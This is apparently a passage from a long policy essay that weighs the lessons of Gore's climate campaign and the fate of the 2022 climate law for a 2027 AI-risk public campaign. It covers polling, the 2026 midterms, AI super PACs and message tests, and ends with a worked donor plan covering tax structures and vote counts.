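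Donors were slow to examine their own decisions too. In *The failure of climate philanthropy*, Gunther complained that few had published an assessment of their climate work, and found only two exceptions. The Rockefeller Family Fund had paid for research into the movement's failure, and an independent report had assessed the ClimateWorks Foundation, a large organization that distributes other foundations' money. That report, which called the effort both "brilliant" and "an epic failure", became public only because WikiLeaks published a board member's hacked emails.

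With no agreed explanation of what had gone wrong, donors drew opposite lessons. Tom Steyer, a billionaire investor, told Gunther that climate action would come from electing progressives. Jonathan Pershing, who ran environmental grants at the Hewlett Foundation, wanted to work with the centre and the right. Nisbet reports that Steyer spent about $150 million in successive elections to mobilise climate voters for Democrats. Donald Trump still won the presidency in 2016. Gore had hoped to create urgency about climate change, but in 2018, eight years after the Senate bill died, the public still gave it a fairly low priority.

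### The 2022 law as a test

The Inflation Reduction Act committed about $369 billion to energy and climate over ten years, mainly through tax credits and other subsidies. It set no cap on emissions. Democrats used reconciliation, so they did not need 60 votes in the Senate. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and the House passed it 220 to 207. No Republican in either chamber voted for it.

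The law won 50 senators' votes, about as many as Joe Lieberman had optimistically counted for an emissions cap in June 2010. So its passage alone does not show that the Senate as a whole had become more willing to act on the climate.

Democrats had become more united. In 2010 many of their 59 senators had doubts, while in 2022 all 50 voted yes, partly because the doubters had left the Senate. By then Arkansas, Louisiana, North Dakota and Indiana no longer had any Democratic senators.

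The deciding vote belonged to Joe Manchin of West Virginia. He had first won his seat in November 2010, after running an advertisement in which he shot a copy of the cap-and-trade bill with a rifle. The article *What Was Philanthropy's Role in Passing the Biggest Climate Bill* describes several efforts to persuade him:

- Bill Gates had cultivated him for at least three years.
- The National Wildlife Federation sent economists to convince him that the bill would help with inflation.
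- The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, used its long relationship with him.
- Activists from the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and others protested at his houseboat and surrounded his car.

Nobody knows which of these mattered most, or whether any did, and none can easily be traced to the Alliance for Climate Protection. The BlueGreen Alliance dates from 2006, before the first We advertisement, and Sunrise began more than six years after the Senate bill died.

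Other groups kept up the kind of local work that the Alliance stopped. Citizens' Climate Lobby, a volunteer organisation founded in 2007, had chapters in every congressional district by the time Gunther wrote. In the year before the law passed, its volunteers held 920 meetings with congressional offices and generated more than 225,000 letters and calls, according to its *Weekly Briefing*. These are the group's own counts of its activity. It did not get the carbon tax it had spent years asking for, but it had people in place when the vote came.

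If the We campaign contributed to the 2022 law, it most plausibly did so by influencing the Democratic Party. Nisbet thinks advocates and their funders clearly strengthened the party's commitment to climate policy, and only Democrats voted for the law. Some of the Alliance's volunteers and staff probably helped. But all the leading Democratic candidates already supported deep emissions cuts when the campaign began, and belief in warming among Democrats fell by eight points while it was running. Strengthening one party's commitment would also differ from the aim of the campaign's advertisements, which was to unite both parties.

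### What Congress repealed in 2025

Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of the law. On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed a budget act that the Senate had passed 51 to 50, this time with no Democratic votes and Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The act ended the tax credits for electric cars after September 2025, and those for rooftop solar and home efficiency improvements after December. To qualify for tax credits, new wind and solar plants had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027. Congress also took back unspent money from several climate programmes.

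The 2025 act keeps tax credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, battery storage and carbon capture into the 2030s, although with new restrictions. By late 2026, the earlier law still subsidised several kinds of clean energy, but most of its direct help for households had ended and the main deadline for new wind and solar projects had passed.

Clean energy was still growing. Gore told Borenstein that 91 percent of new American electricity generation was renewable. Falling costs explain some of that, and developers also had a reason to hurry before the deadline.

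Supporters had hoped that local investment would protect the law. In August 2024, the Climate Reality Project's *Two years later* counted 646 projects that companies had announced or begun, with 334,565 jobs in 47 states and Puerto Rico. That is about one job for every thousand Americans, and many did not exist yet. The projects may have helped save some credits, but they did not persuade enough Republicans to keep the whole law.

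Laws that only one party supports do sometimes last. Luers warned in 2013 that a policy is hard to carry out if it wins a vote without strong political support, and used the Affordable Care Act as her example. That law passed without Republican votes, but most of it survived when Republicans tried to repeal it in 2017 and millions of people stood to lose health insurance. People have much less reason to protest losing a tax credit on a future car.

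The repeal makes the Alliance's original aim look better, because some Republican support would have made a climate law safer, even if Gingrich, who soon disavowed his advertisement, was a poor choice for building that support. The repeal also lowers any return from the 2022 law that can be credited to the campaign. If the intact law would have been worth $100 billion after costs, the campaign needed to raise its chance of passing by about 0.15 percentage points to pay for itself, or 0.3 points if repeal removed half the benefits. Both figures are small enough that a modest delayed effect could have justified the spending. But the same calculation would justify almost any climate group that was active before 2022, so it can't replace evidence that the Alliance helped.

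### Telling a delayed effect from none

Opinion surveys would be a poor way to look for an effect after so long. Detecting an effect of half a percentage point instead of two would take about 16 times as many interviews, or roughly 134,000 in each group.

Records of what people did are more promising. The Climate Reality Project could check how many of its 2008 to 2010 recruits were still volunteering, donating or contacting Congress in 2022. That would give an upper limit on the campaign's lasting effect on them, because many would have become active without the Alliance. Researchers could also compare districts where the Alliance placed organisers with similar districts that narrowly missed getting one. If the districts with organisers had no more active volunteers a decade later, the field campaign probably had little lasting effect. Interviews with the staff who wrote the 2022 law might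 show whether any had started out in the campaign, though memories of what influenced them are unreliable.

A new campaign could do better by deciding at the start which effects should last and when to measure them. Without a set date, its supporters could answer every disappointing result by asking for more time. It could also keep a random group of recruits off its mailing list for comparison. With 2.5 million names, the Alliance could have set aside 50,000 people and still written to 98 percent of its members. State voter files show who voted in each election, so the Alliance could have compared the two groups years later without a survey. If it had matched everyone to those files and about half of them normally voted, it could have detected a rise in turnout of around 0.6 percentage points. Turnout is only a rough measure of pressure on Congress, but the comparison would have shown whether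 years of emails made people more likely to vote.

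## Checking whether the comparison with AI risk holds

Six things matter most in comparing an AI campaign with the Alliance's: where voters and parties stand, how much the issue matters in elections, who opposes the campaign, what it asks for, who funds it, and how much time it has. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that an AI campaign would be easier than Gore's in some of these respects and harder in others.

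### Opinion before the parties take sides

Most Americans expect harm from AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55 percent said it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). An October poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) found that 57 percent considered AI bad for society and 42 percent considered it good. That same month, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

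Many people also accept the central claim about AI risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about AI threatening human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But people can tell a pollster they are concerned about a danger without feeling strongly about it. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people worried much more about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

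These worries do not yet follow party lines. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) found that opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI, was rising in every partisan group. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), voters trusted neither party to handle AI. By contrast, when the We campaign began, Democrats and Republicans were already 34 points apart on whether the earth was warming.

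Party leaders differ more than their voters. According to an analysis quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), by October 2025 Republicans were following the Trump administration in questioning any regulation of the AI industry, while Democrats stressed consumer protection. Some prominent conservatives disagree with the administration. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed the same declaration of AI policy priorities as Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader. Republican leaders were similarly divided on climate in early 2008.

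Public opinion gives an AI campaign an easier start than the Alliance had. The campaign could lose that advantage quickly, because voters with no firm view on AI can still adopt their party's.

### What the midterms showed about salience

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and analysts disagree about how much AI affected the result. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, in Time magazine, Chow (2026) credited opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races.

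Two polls seem to contradict each other even more sharply. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*).

Both results can be right if the pollsters asked different kinds of question. Suppose every voter cares most about the cost of living and 56 percent also care a good deal about data centres. AI would score zero if pollsters asked for one main reason, and 56 percent if they asked people to rate each issue. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills and water use. Cygnal's measure is closer to Zoi's old target of making climate a top-three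 voting issue. On that measure, AI does no better than climate did in January 2009, when climate came last of 20 priorities.

Voters did act where they had something specific to vote on. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. According to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke in a Newsweek webinar covered by Mills, Democratic and Republican areas voted much the same way. There were no comparable votes on climate in 2008.

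Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, costing perhaps $60 million in total. It had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it, so this many probably wouldn't have run these advertisements if they had found the message ineffective.

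Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep using the message, and many of the advertisements it counted were about living costs or corruption. The advertisements also risk dividing voters by party, because the campaigns that ran them had strong reasons to make AI a Democratic issue. Gore's side failed to keep climate change bipartisan even though it tried. If Republicans come to hear criticism of AI companies as criticism of themselves, the agreement among voters may not last.

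It therefore looks somewhat easier to make AI in general a salient issue, though not necessarily AI risk. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought voters were angry that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. A campaign about AI risk would have to connect that anger to the safety of the most advanced models, and the election did not test whether it could.

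### A rich industry with a poor election record

The AI industry organised against regulation before most voters had heard of any bill. Much of its election money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the president of OpenAI. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules.

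Unlike the coal companies, the AI industry is divided. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, a network that wants binding safety rules, according to Gage. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but its chief executive gave $1 million to Public First's political side. Gage reports that industry-aligned super PACs spent $27.9 million and their opponents spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes another count that totals $79 million, about $7 million more than Gage's combined figures.

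The table gives the results of the general election by network, from Gage's account.

| Network | Aim | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mainly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding safety rules, with support from both parties | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
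| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Making industry money a liability for candidates | All ten of their targets lost, nine of them Republicans |

(The last two groups claim 11 victories, but both targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so they beat ten people.)

Party explains nearly all of these results. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, so a group that had picked Democrats at random would also have had an excellent record. Public First supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost, as one would expect if its money had made no difference.

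A Democratic primary in New York City in June allows a comparison without party differences. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get an opponent of regulation. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

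The industry's losses may have made legislators less afraid of it, which would matter more than the seats. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily to punish its critics in 2024. White (2026) pointed out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the power of groups like Fairshake comes from legislators' fear of them, and she thinks their losses have weakened that power. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI networks too.

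But the climate bill's opponents gained ground while companies lobbied and senators negotiated the details, and the bill's defeat did not come at an election. AI companies could afford to lobby far more heavily. In March 2026, Bloomberg put the combined spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google at $650 billion, and a thousandth of that would be more than eight times what all the AI super PACs spent. Anthropic's support for regulation could also weaken once a bill has specific terms, as ConocoPhillips's and Caterpillar's support for cap-and-trade did. An AI campaign will probably find opposition harder to overcome than the Alliance did, even though the industry has made a poor start.

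### A request that fits in one sentence

The Alliance had no bill to support when it launched, and the bill it eventually supported was hard to explain. An AI campaign in late 2026 could support a specific bill from the start. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would set federal rules for the most advanced models. Hashim expects Congress to go further in early 2027 by setting tough safety standards and requiring government testing and approval of the most powerful models. Others have proposed making developers legally liable for harm, creating an agency to evaluate AI systems before release, and requiring companies to report dangerous incidents.

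The main idea is that companies should not release their most powerful AI systems until an independent inspector has tested them, and a volunteer could explain that on a doorstep. People already know of similar rules for medicines and aircraft. The rule would also add no obvious charge to household bills, so opponents would struggle to invent a label as damaging as "cap and tax".

Leading the Future's backers also argue that regulation would protect the companies already in the lead and help China. Supporters of regulation could divide over preemption, which means letting a federal law override stricter state laws. Environmentalists split similarly over a proposal in the Senate climate bill to remove the Environmental Protection Agency's power over carbon. A volunteer who can explain testing may not be able to tell a neighbour why the state should give up its own law.

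The most popular request in 2026 was to stop local data centres, which would do little to reduce AI risk. Technology journalist Casey Newton warned that companies can move data centres to other states or countries (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). A campaign that relied on anger about electricity bills could therefore win the measure its supporters wanted without affecting the most dangerous models. Repower America ran a similar risk when it advertised jobs and clean energy instead of the emissions cap.

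The request is easier to explain than cap-and-trade. Getting it into law is harder in one respect, because Obama wanted a climate bill, while President Trump has tried to remove restrictions on AI companies. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators, in which case four Republicans could get a bill past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators, or 11 Republicans. Hashim thinks the defeat makes Trump more likely, but not certain, to sign a strong bill.

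### Extinction is the weakest message in two tests

Two studies tested which AI harms would get people to act, and human extinction came last in both.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ends its control over its future). On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

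Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Scores for the messages about children also varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average. They came last or second to last in most age and political groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds placed them fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

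This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose among messages, so they can't call every one important. But it cannot show how well any message works on its own. If one message would get 10 percent of people to call Congress and another would get 9 percent, the second could lose most of the comparisons and still be well worth using. The study also had no control group that saw no messages, so even the winning message might have had little effect.

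The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a larger test in Britain in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

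The two studies agree about extinction but not about the best alternative. Jobs came first in the American study, which did not test environmental harm, but well behind environmental harm in the British study. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a possible reason. People in their focus groups cared a lot about jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw a reason for political action. A planned data centre, by contrast, is decided on locally, and residents have a set date on which they can object.

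The Social Change Lab also offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter of them signed. That is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing takes a few seconds and the participants had just finished reading about the problem. Signing doesn't show that they would phone a legislator two months later, and neither did being on the Alliance's email list.

A survey of willingness to act can reasonably guide the choice between messages, but it is poor at forecasting how many people will act. The data centre votes fit the British ranking, since voters turned out against something local and environmental. They do not confirm it, because they took place in another country and there was no comparable measure about extinction on the ballot.

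A campaign could still mention extinction despite a weak result. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. The message has also worked better with a narrower audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading universities, think tanks and government to take the danger seriously. If politicians lead public opinion, as Brulle's study of climate polls suggested, a message that persuades a few hundred officials may be valuable even if it doesn't move most voters.

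Campaigners are already choosing between these approaches. In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched $8 million of advertisements called "Protect what's human". One asks whether children will grow up with real friends and teachers, and another is about workers' hands (Combs, *'Protect what's human'*). These subjects match the two strongest in the American study. At an illustrative price of $20 per thousand viewings, $8 million would buy 400 million viewings, or one or two for each American adult. The advertisement about workers' hands ends by telling viewers to "regulate AI", which is about as specific as the Alliance's early requests.

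ControlAI, a British nonprofit, talks openly about extinction and pays popular video creators to reach an audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and another, with the science programme SciShow, drew 1.8 million. The creators clearly brought the audience, but the views do not show whether anyone changed their mind or contacted a politician.

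Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said he took a range of views on AI seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Viewers may trust him more for his candor. But it is risky to use a messenger who does not share a campaign's main position, and the Alliance took a similar risk with Gingrich.

Climate campaigners also had a scientific consensus to cite. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. A danger can be serious without being imminent, and some researchers who build these systems warn of the danger themselves. Still, viewers who look for expert disagreement will find it more easily than they would on climate change, which makes the extinction message harder to defend.

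### Donors who own part of the industry

Critics accused Gore of seeking laws that would make his investments more valuable. Donors who made their money from shares in AI companies would face that charge more directly, because they would own part of the industry they wanted the government to regulate.

Super PACs backed by Meta and by OpenAI's leaders already call AI safety advocates "doomers" and say the rules those advocates want would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn are among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and both invested early in Anthropic.

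The accusation is plausible only for some rules. A licence that only the largest companies could afford might protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. A long pause on training more powerful models would probably lower the value of Anthropic's shares, so a shareholder who paid for a campaign demanding one would be acting against their financial interest. The public would need to know which rule a donor wanted before it could judge the donor's motive.

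Donors would also face criticism from the other side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement risk being too close to AI companies and too reluctant to propose rules that would really hurt them. Gore didn't have this problem, because nobody suspected him of being lenient towards the coal industry.

The same wealth could pay for a campaign much larger than Gore's. If people who hold $100 billion of AI shares gave away 1 percent of that amount each year to influence public opinion, they would give $1 billion a year. That is ten times the annual spending Gore announced and about 30 times what the Alliance spent on advertising in 2009. Anthropic has already given Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million, more than the Alliance spent on advertising that year.

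AI risk donors can raise money more easily than the Alliance could, which would remove one of its main limits, but they would attract more scrutiny and find it harder to be believed. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks large sums on both sides have already led policymakers to treat AI safety as something to embrace or to fight. Gifts that depend on share prices could also shrink suddenly, as the Alliance's income did after the financial crisis.

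### A campaign slower than its subject

Almost 28 months passed between the first We advertisement and the end of the Senate bill. An AI campaign might have much less time. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* advises supporters of AI legislation to prepare for the period just after the midterms and to finish before the next primaries make compromise harder. A three-year campaign that began in January 2027 could still be hiring when the first big vote took place, and would still be advertising after the 2028 presidential election.

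The evidence a campaign relies on also goes out of date faster. Expectations of harm from AI rose by 11 points in less than a year, and the American message test took place before local disputes over data centres reached so many ballots. A message that did well in October 2025 may no longer be the best choice.

The climate case is least reassuring on timing. The climate movement's second chance came 12 years after its defeat, and AI companies could release many generations of models in that time. A victory in the late 2030s would be little comfort to advocates who think the main danger will arrive within a few years. Building a movement slowly would still help if Congress passes a weak law in 2027, or none, because organisers and trained volunteers would be ready for the next attempt.

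### Where climate stood in 2007, or somewhere else

Some advocates think AI politics is where climate politics was in 2007, just before the parties divided. Washington does look similar, in that Republican leaders disagree with one another, companies are lobbying on both sides, and a new Democratic majority wants to act. If the comparison holds, the danger for an AI campaign is that, as with climate, one party adopts the cause, the other turns against it, and a bill falls a few votes short.

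Democratic and Republican voters, however, were divided on climate well before 2007. Voters' views of AI look more like their views of climate in 1997, just before the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty and the two parties' supporters moved apart. Starting early therefore does not protect against a partisan split if a president or a party leads the campaign.

Others could fairly object that climate is the wrong model. People already encounter AI at work and on their children's phones, while in 2008 the worst effects of warming seemed decades away. Safety rules for AI would fall first on a few companies, whereas a cap on carbon affected the price of almost everything. Newton compares AI to social media instead. Anger at social media companies grew after 2016, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation, and judges and juries ended up doing much of the regulating.

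The climate comparison is most useful as a warning that voters can split by party, and it is a poor guide to timing or to how a bill should work. The social media case shows that a campaign can keep the support of both parties' voters and still not get a law passed. Polls by party should show fairly soon which danger is greater for AI. If Republican support for safety rules falls sharply once Democrats bring a bill to a vote in 2027, AI will be repeating the climate pattern. If the bill stalls even though support holds up in both parties, social media will have been the better comparison.

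## Planning an AI risk campaign: a worked example for a donor

Suppose a donor made a fortune by investing early in an AI company and wants to spend $100 million over three years, starting in January 2027, on a public campaign to reduce AI risk. She holds the money in shares that cost her almost nothing. The donor and her budget are invented, but the tax rules and vote counts are those of late 2026.

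### Naming the decision and counting the votes

She first has to decide what she wants and from whom. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, describes three kinds of bill that Democrats plan to introduce. One would protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. It has the best prospects, because Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, calls the issue a priority, but it would do little about the most dangerous systems. Another would clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, which suits a donor who doubts that regulators can keep up with the technology. The third would require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. The donor chooses testing before release, because it can prevent harm and is easy to explain. After six months, she can check that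 the campaign is still focused on this goal by asking each member of her staff which bill it supports.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, and NBC News expects them to have 259 in the House. The donor can use *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026) and the Reuters report to work out what each route to passing a law would require.

| Route | What it takes |
|---|---|
| President Trump signs the bill | A House majority and 60 senators to end debate, so at least four Republicans |
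| Congress overrides his veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 and 31 Republicans |
| Leaders attach the rule to a bill that Congress must pass every year | Enough votes to keep it in, and a president unwilling to veto the whole bill |

These are minimums. If three Democrats refuse to support the bill, it needs seven Republicans just to end debate. Three could easily refuse, since Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, supported more than 15 Democrats in 2026. Reconciliation would avoid the filibuster, but the president could still veto the bill.

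Sarah Binder, a political scientist, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators sit near the middle. Going from four Republicans to 11 may therefore be easier than it looks, though it would mean a weaker bill. The donor should write down her minimum terms in advance, such as independent testers and government power to stop a release.

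Reuters reports steep odds for any AI legislation under the current president, whereas Hashim is more hopeful. The donor needs a plan for both outcomes. Her third year begins in January 2029, when a new president takes office, so she should save some money for a second attempt then.

Before spending anything, her staff should record how they expect each senator to vote and why. They can then update the list every month. If the only senators who move to yes are Democrats who were already leaning that way, the campaign is reaching the wrong people.

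### How much to announce

Announcing the full $100 million would attract press coverage and might make legislators take the campaign seriously. It would also help opponents raise money, as Gore's announcement of his $300 million budget did.

The AI industry seems to have made the same mistake in 2026. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, decided to start giving to candidates after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. Industry-aligned super PACs ended up spending far less than $125 million, and less than their opponents. Some of those opponents would have given anyway, but the large figure helped motivate others.

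The donor should announce only her first instalment, $30 million. If opponents quote her budget in their fundraising letters, she has announced too much. She would do better to publish her holdings and explain how the bill would affect them than to stay anonymous. She could stay anonymous, since tax-exempt groups generally have to name large donors only to the IRS, according to the Congressional Research Service. But that is risky for someone who owns AI shares, because a leak would make an ordinary gift look like a scheme.

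### Dividing the money under the tax rules

A gift to a 501(c)(3) charity earns the donor a tax deduction, while a gift to a 501(c)(4) buys freedom to lobby.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026), an individual who gives long-held shares to a public charity can generally deduct their full market value and pays no tax on the gain. She can deduct such gifts up to 30 percent of her income each year and carry any excess forward for up to five years. The limit for cash is 60 percent. Since the start of 2026, she can deduct only the portion of her giving above 0.5 percent of her income, and each dollar deducted saves at most 35 cents in tax.

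A donor who gives shares to a 501(c)(4) gets no deduction. But according to Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016), the donor owes no capital gains tax or gift tax, and the organisation generally owes no tax when it sells the shares. The best-known example is the businessman Barre Seid, who gave his company to a conservative 501(c)(4), which sold it for more than $1.6 billion. Rosenthal, in *Congress Could End Tax Breaks for Gifts to Non-Profits with Political Agendas*, calculates that Seid would have owed close to $400 million in tax if he had sold the company first.

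The donor puts $30 million into a charity and $70 million into a 501(c)(4). If she sold the $70 million in shares herself, she would owe about $16.7 million in federal tax, at 23.8 percent. Giving them to the 501(c)(4) instead of the charity means forgoing deductions worth up to $24.5 million, though only if her income is high enough to use them. In Bloomberg Government's *Do Tax Rules Still Favor Charity Over Social Welfare Donations?* (2025), the tax lawyer Marshall Feiring says a gift to a 501(c)(4) may be just as worthwhile for people who can no longer benefit from a deduction.

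The charity would spend $10 million a year. The IRS formula would let it spend up to $650,000 of that on lobbying: $225,000 plus 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million. Only a quarter of the $650,000, or $162,500, could go to appeals asking the public to contact legislators, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). The charity could instead rely on an older and vaguer rule that lobbying be "no substantial part" of its work. Chung (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations*, notes that courts have accepted shares of between 5 and 20 percent. That would allow $500,000 to $2 million, but the charity could lose its tax exemption if it misjudged the limit.

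The charity can still pay for advertisements that explain why companies should test powerful models. Under the IRS formula, a message to the public counts as lobbying only if it expresses a view on specific legislation and includes a call to action, according to Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2018). The 501(c)(4) should pay for any advertisement that does both.

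Money already in a private foundation is much less flexible, because the foundation owes tax on any lobbying it does. It can still fund groups that lobby. Bartosiewicz and Miley explain that a foundation may give a charity general support, or fund a specific project up to the amount of the project's non-lobbying budget. If a $1 million project includes $200,000 of lobbying, the foundation can contribute up to $800,000.

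If the donor gives shares to a super PAC, the gift counts as a sale, so she pays capital gains tax, and her name becomes public. A 501(c)(4) that supports candidates owes a 21 percent tax on its election spending or its net investment income, whichever is less. If it sold $70 million of shares in 2027 and spent $5 million on elections that year, it would owe about $1 million. It could avoid most of that tax by spending the $5 million in 2028 instead, when it would have less investment income.

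These rules may change. Members of Congress have objected to the tax benefits that founders of Anthropic and OpenAI would get by giving shares to charity, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. Rosenthal wants Congress to tax gifts of shares to a 501(c)(4) as sales. The law firm Steptoe says court decisions, executive actions and state laws are changing what these organisations must do to comply.

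A bigger worry is that a campaign that kept its money in AI shares could lose much of it just as it began to succeed. Technology stocks fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. The donor should transfer the shares early, and the charity and the 501(c)(4) should sell them at once. She should also divide the money so that the 501(c)(4) doesn't run short before a vote while the charity still has plenty.

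### Choosing messengers and testing messages

No law can pass without Republican votes, so the campaign needs people whom Republican voters trust. Serving politicians attract more attention than retired officials, engineers, clergy or local employers, but they may face a primary and so have more to lose by sticking to their position.

The donor should assume that at least one messenger will recant. Before filming, each messenger should sign a short statement that names the bill. No one should appear in more than a tenth of the advertising, and the campaign should have a replacement ready to air within a day. If someone changes sides, the campaign can publish the signed statement once and move on. If a messenger's staff keep asking for vaguer wording, as Gingrich's did, that is an early sign that the messenger may recant.

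Messages need the same caution. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, launched a campaign of films and outdoor advertisements against superintelligence. In *rcc's Shortform*, on the web forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that a film from the campaign never defined superintelligence or explained why it would threaten people. Another commenter thought the film was fine because many viewers already distrusted AI companies.

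The campaign could settle that argument by showing the film to 2,500 people and an unrelated one to another 2,500, then asking both groups to contact a legislator. A sample of that size would usually detect a rise from 10 to 12.5 percent in the share who do so. At $20 an interview, the test would cost $100,000. Messages that pass could then go through a holdout test in a few media markets before the donor pays for a large campaign.

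The argument for skipping these steps is that a bill might reach the Senate floor before the results arrive. But a survey experiment takes only weeks, so the donor could still run that part. She should be suspicious if every message passes, or if staff report views and sign-ups instead of the results they agreed to measure.

### Hiring organisers before the vote

At $60,000 a year each, $30 million would pay for about 165 organisers for three years, or 11 in each of 15 states, compared with the Alliance's two or three per state.

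The donor could build a new organisation or pay existing groups, such as unions, churches and parents' associations. A new organisation would keep to her message but would spend its first months looking for members. Existing groups already have members and are known to legislators, but they will want a say in what the campaign demands. Congress could act early in 2027, so the time saved is a reason to choose existing groups. The donor can protect herself by funding only groups that accept her minimum terms in writing.

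If the same few dozen people make most of the calls in a state, the organisers there are tiring out existing supporters instead of finding new ones.

### Keeping money for the reply and for the law

The first vote may be the donor's best chance, but if she spends everything before it, she will have nothing left when opponents respond. Leading the Future still had more than $31 million in mid-2026, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, as Curi reports.

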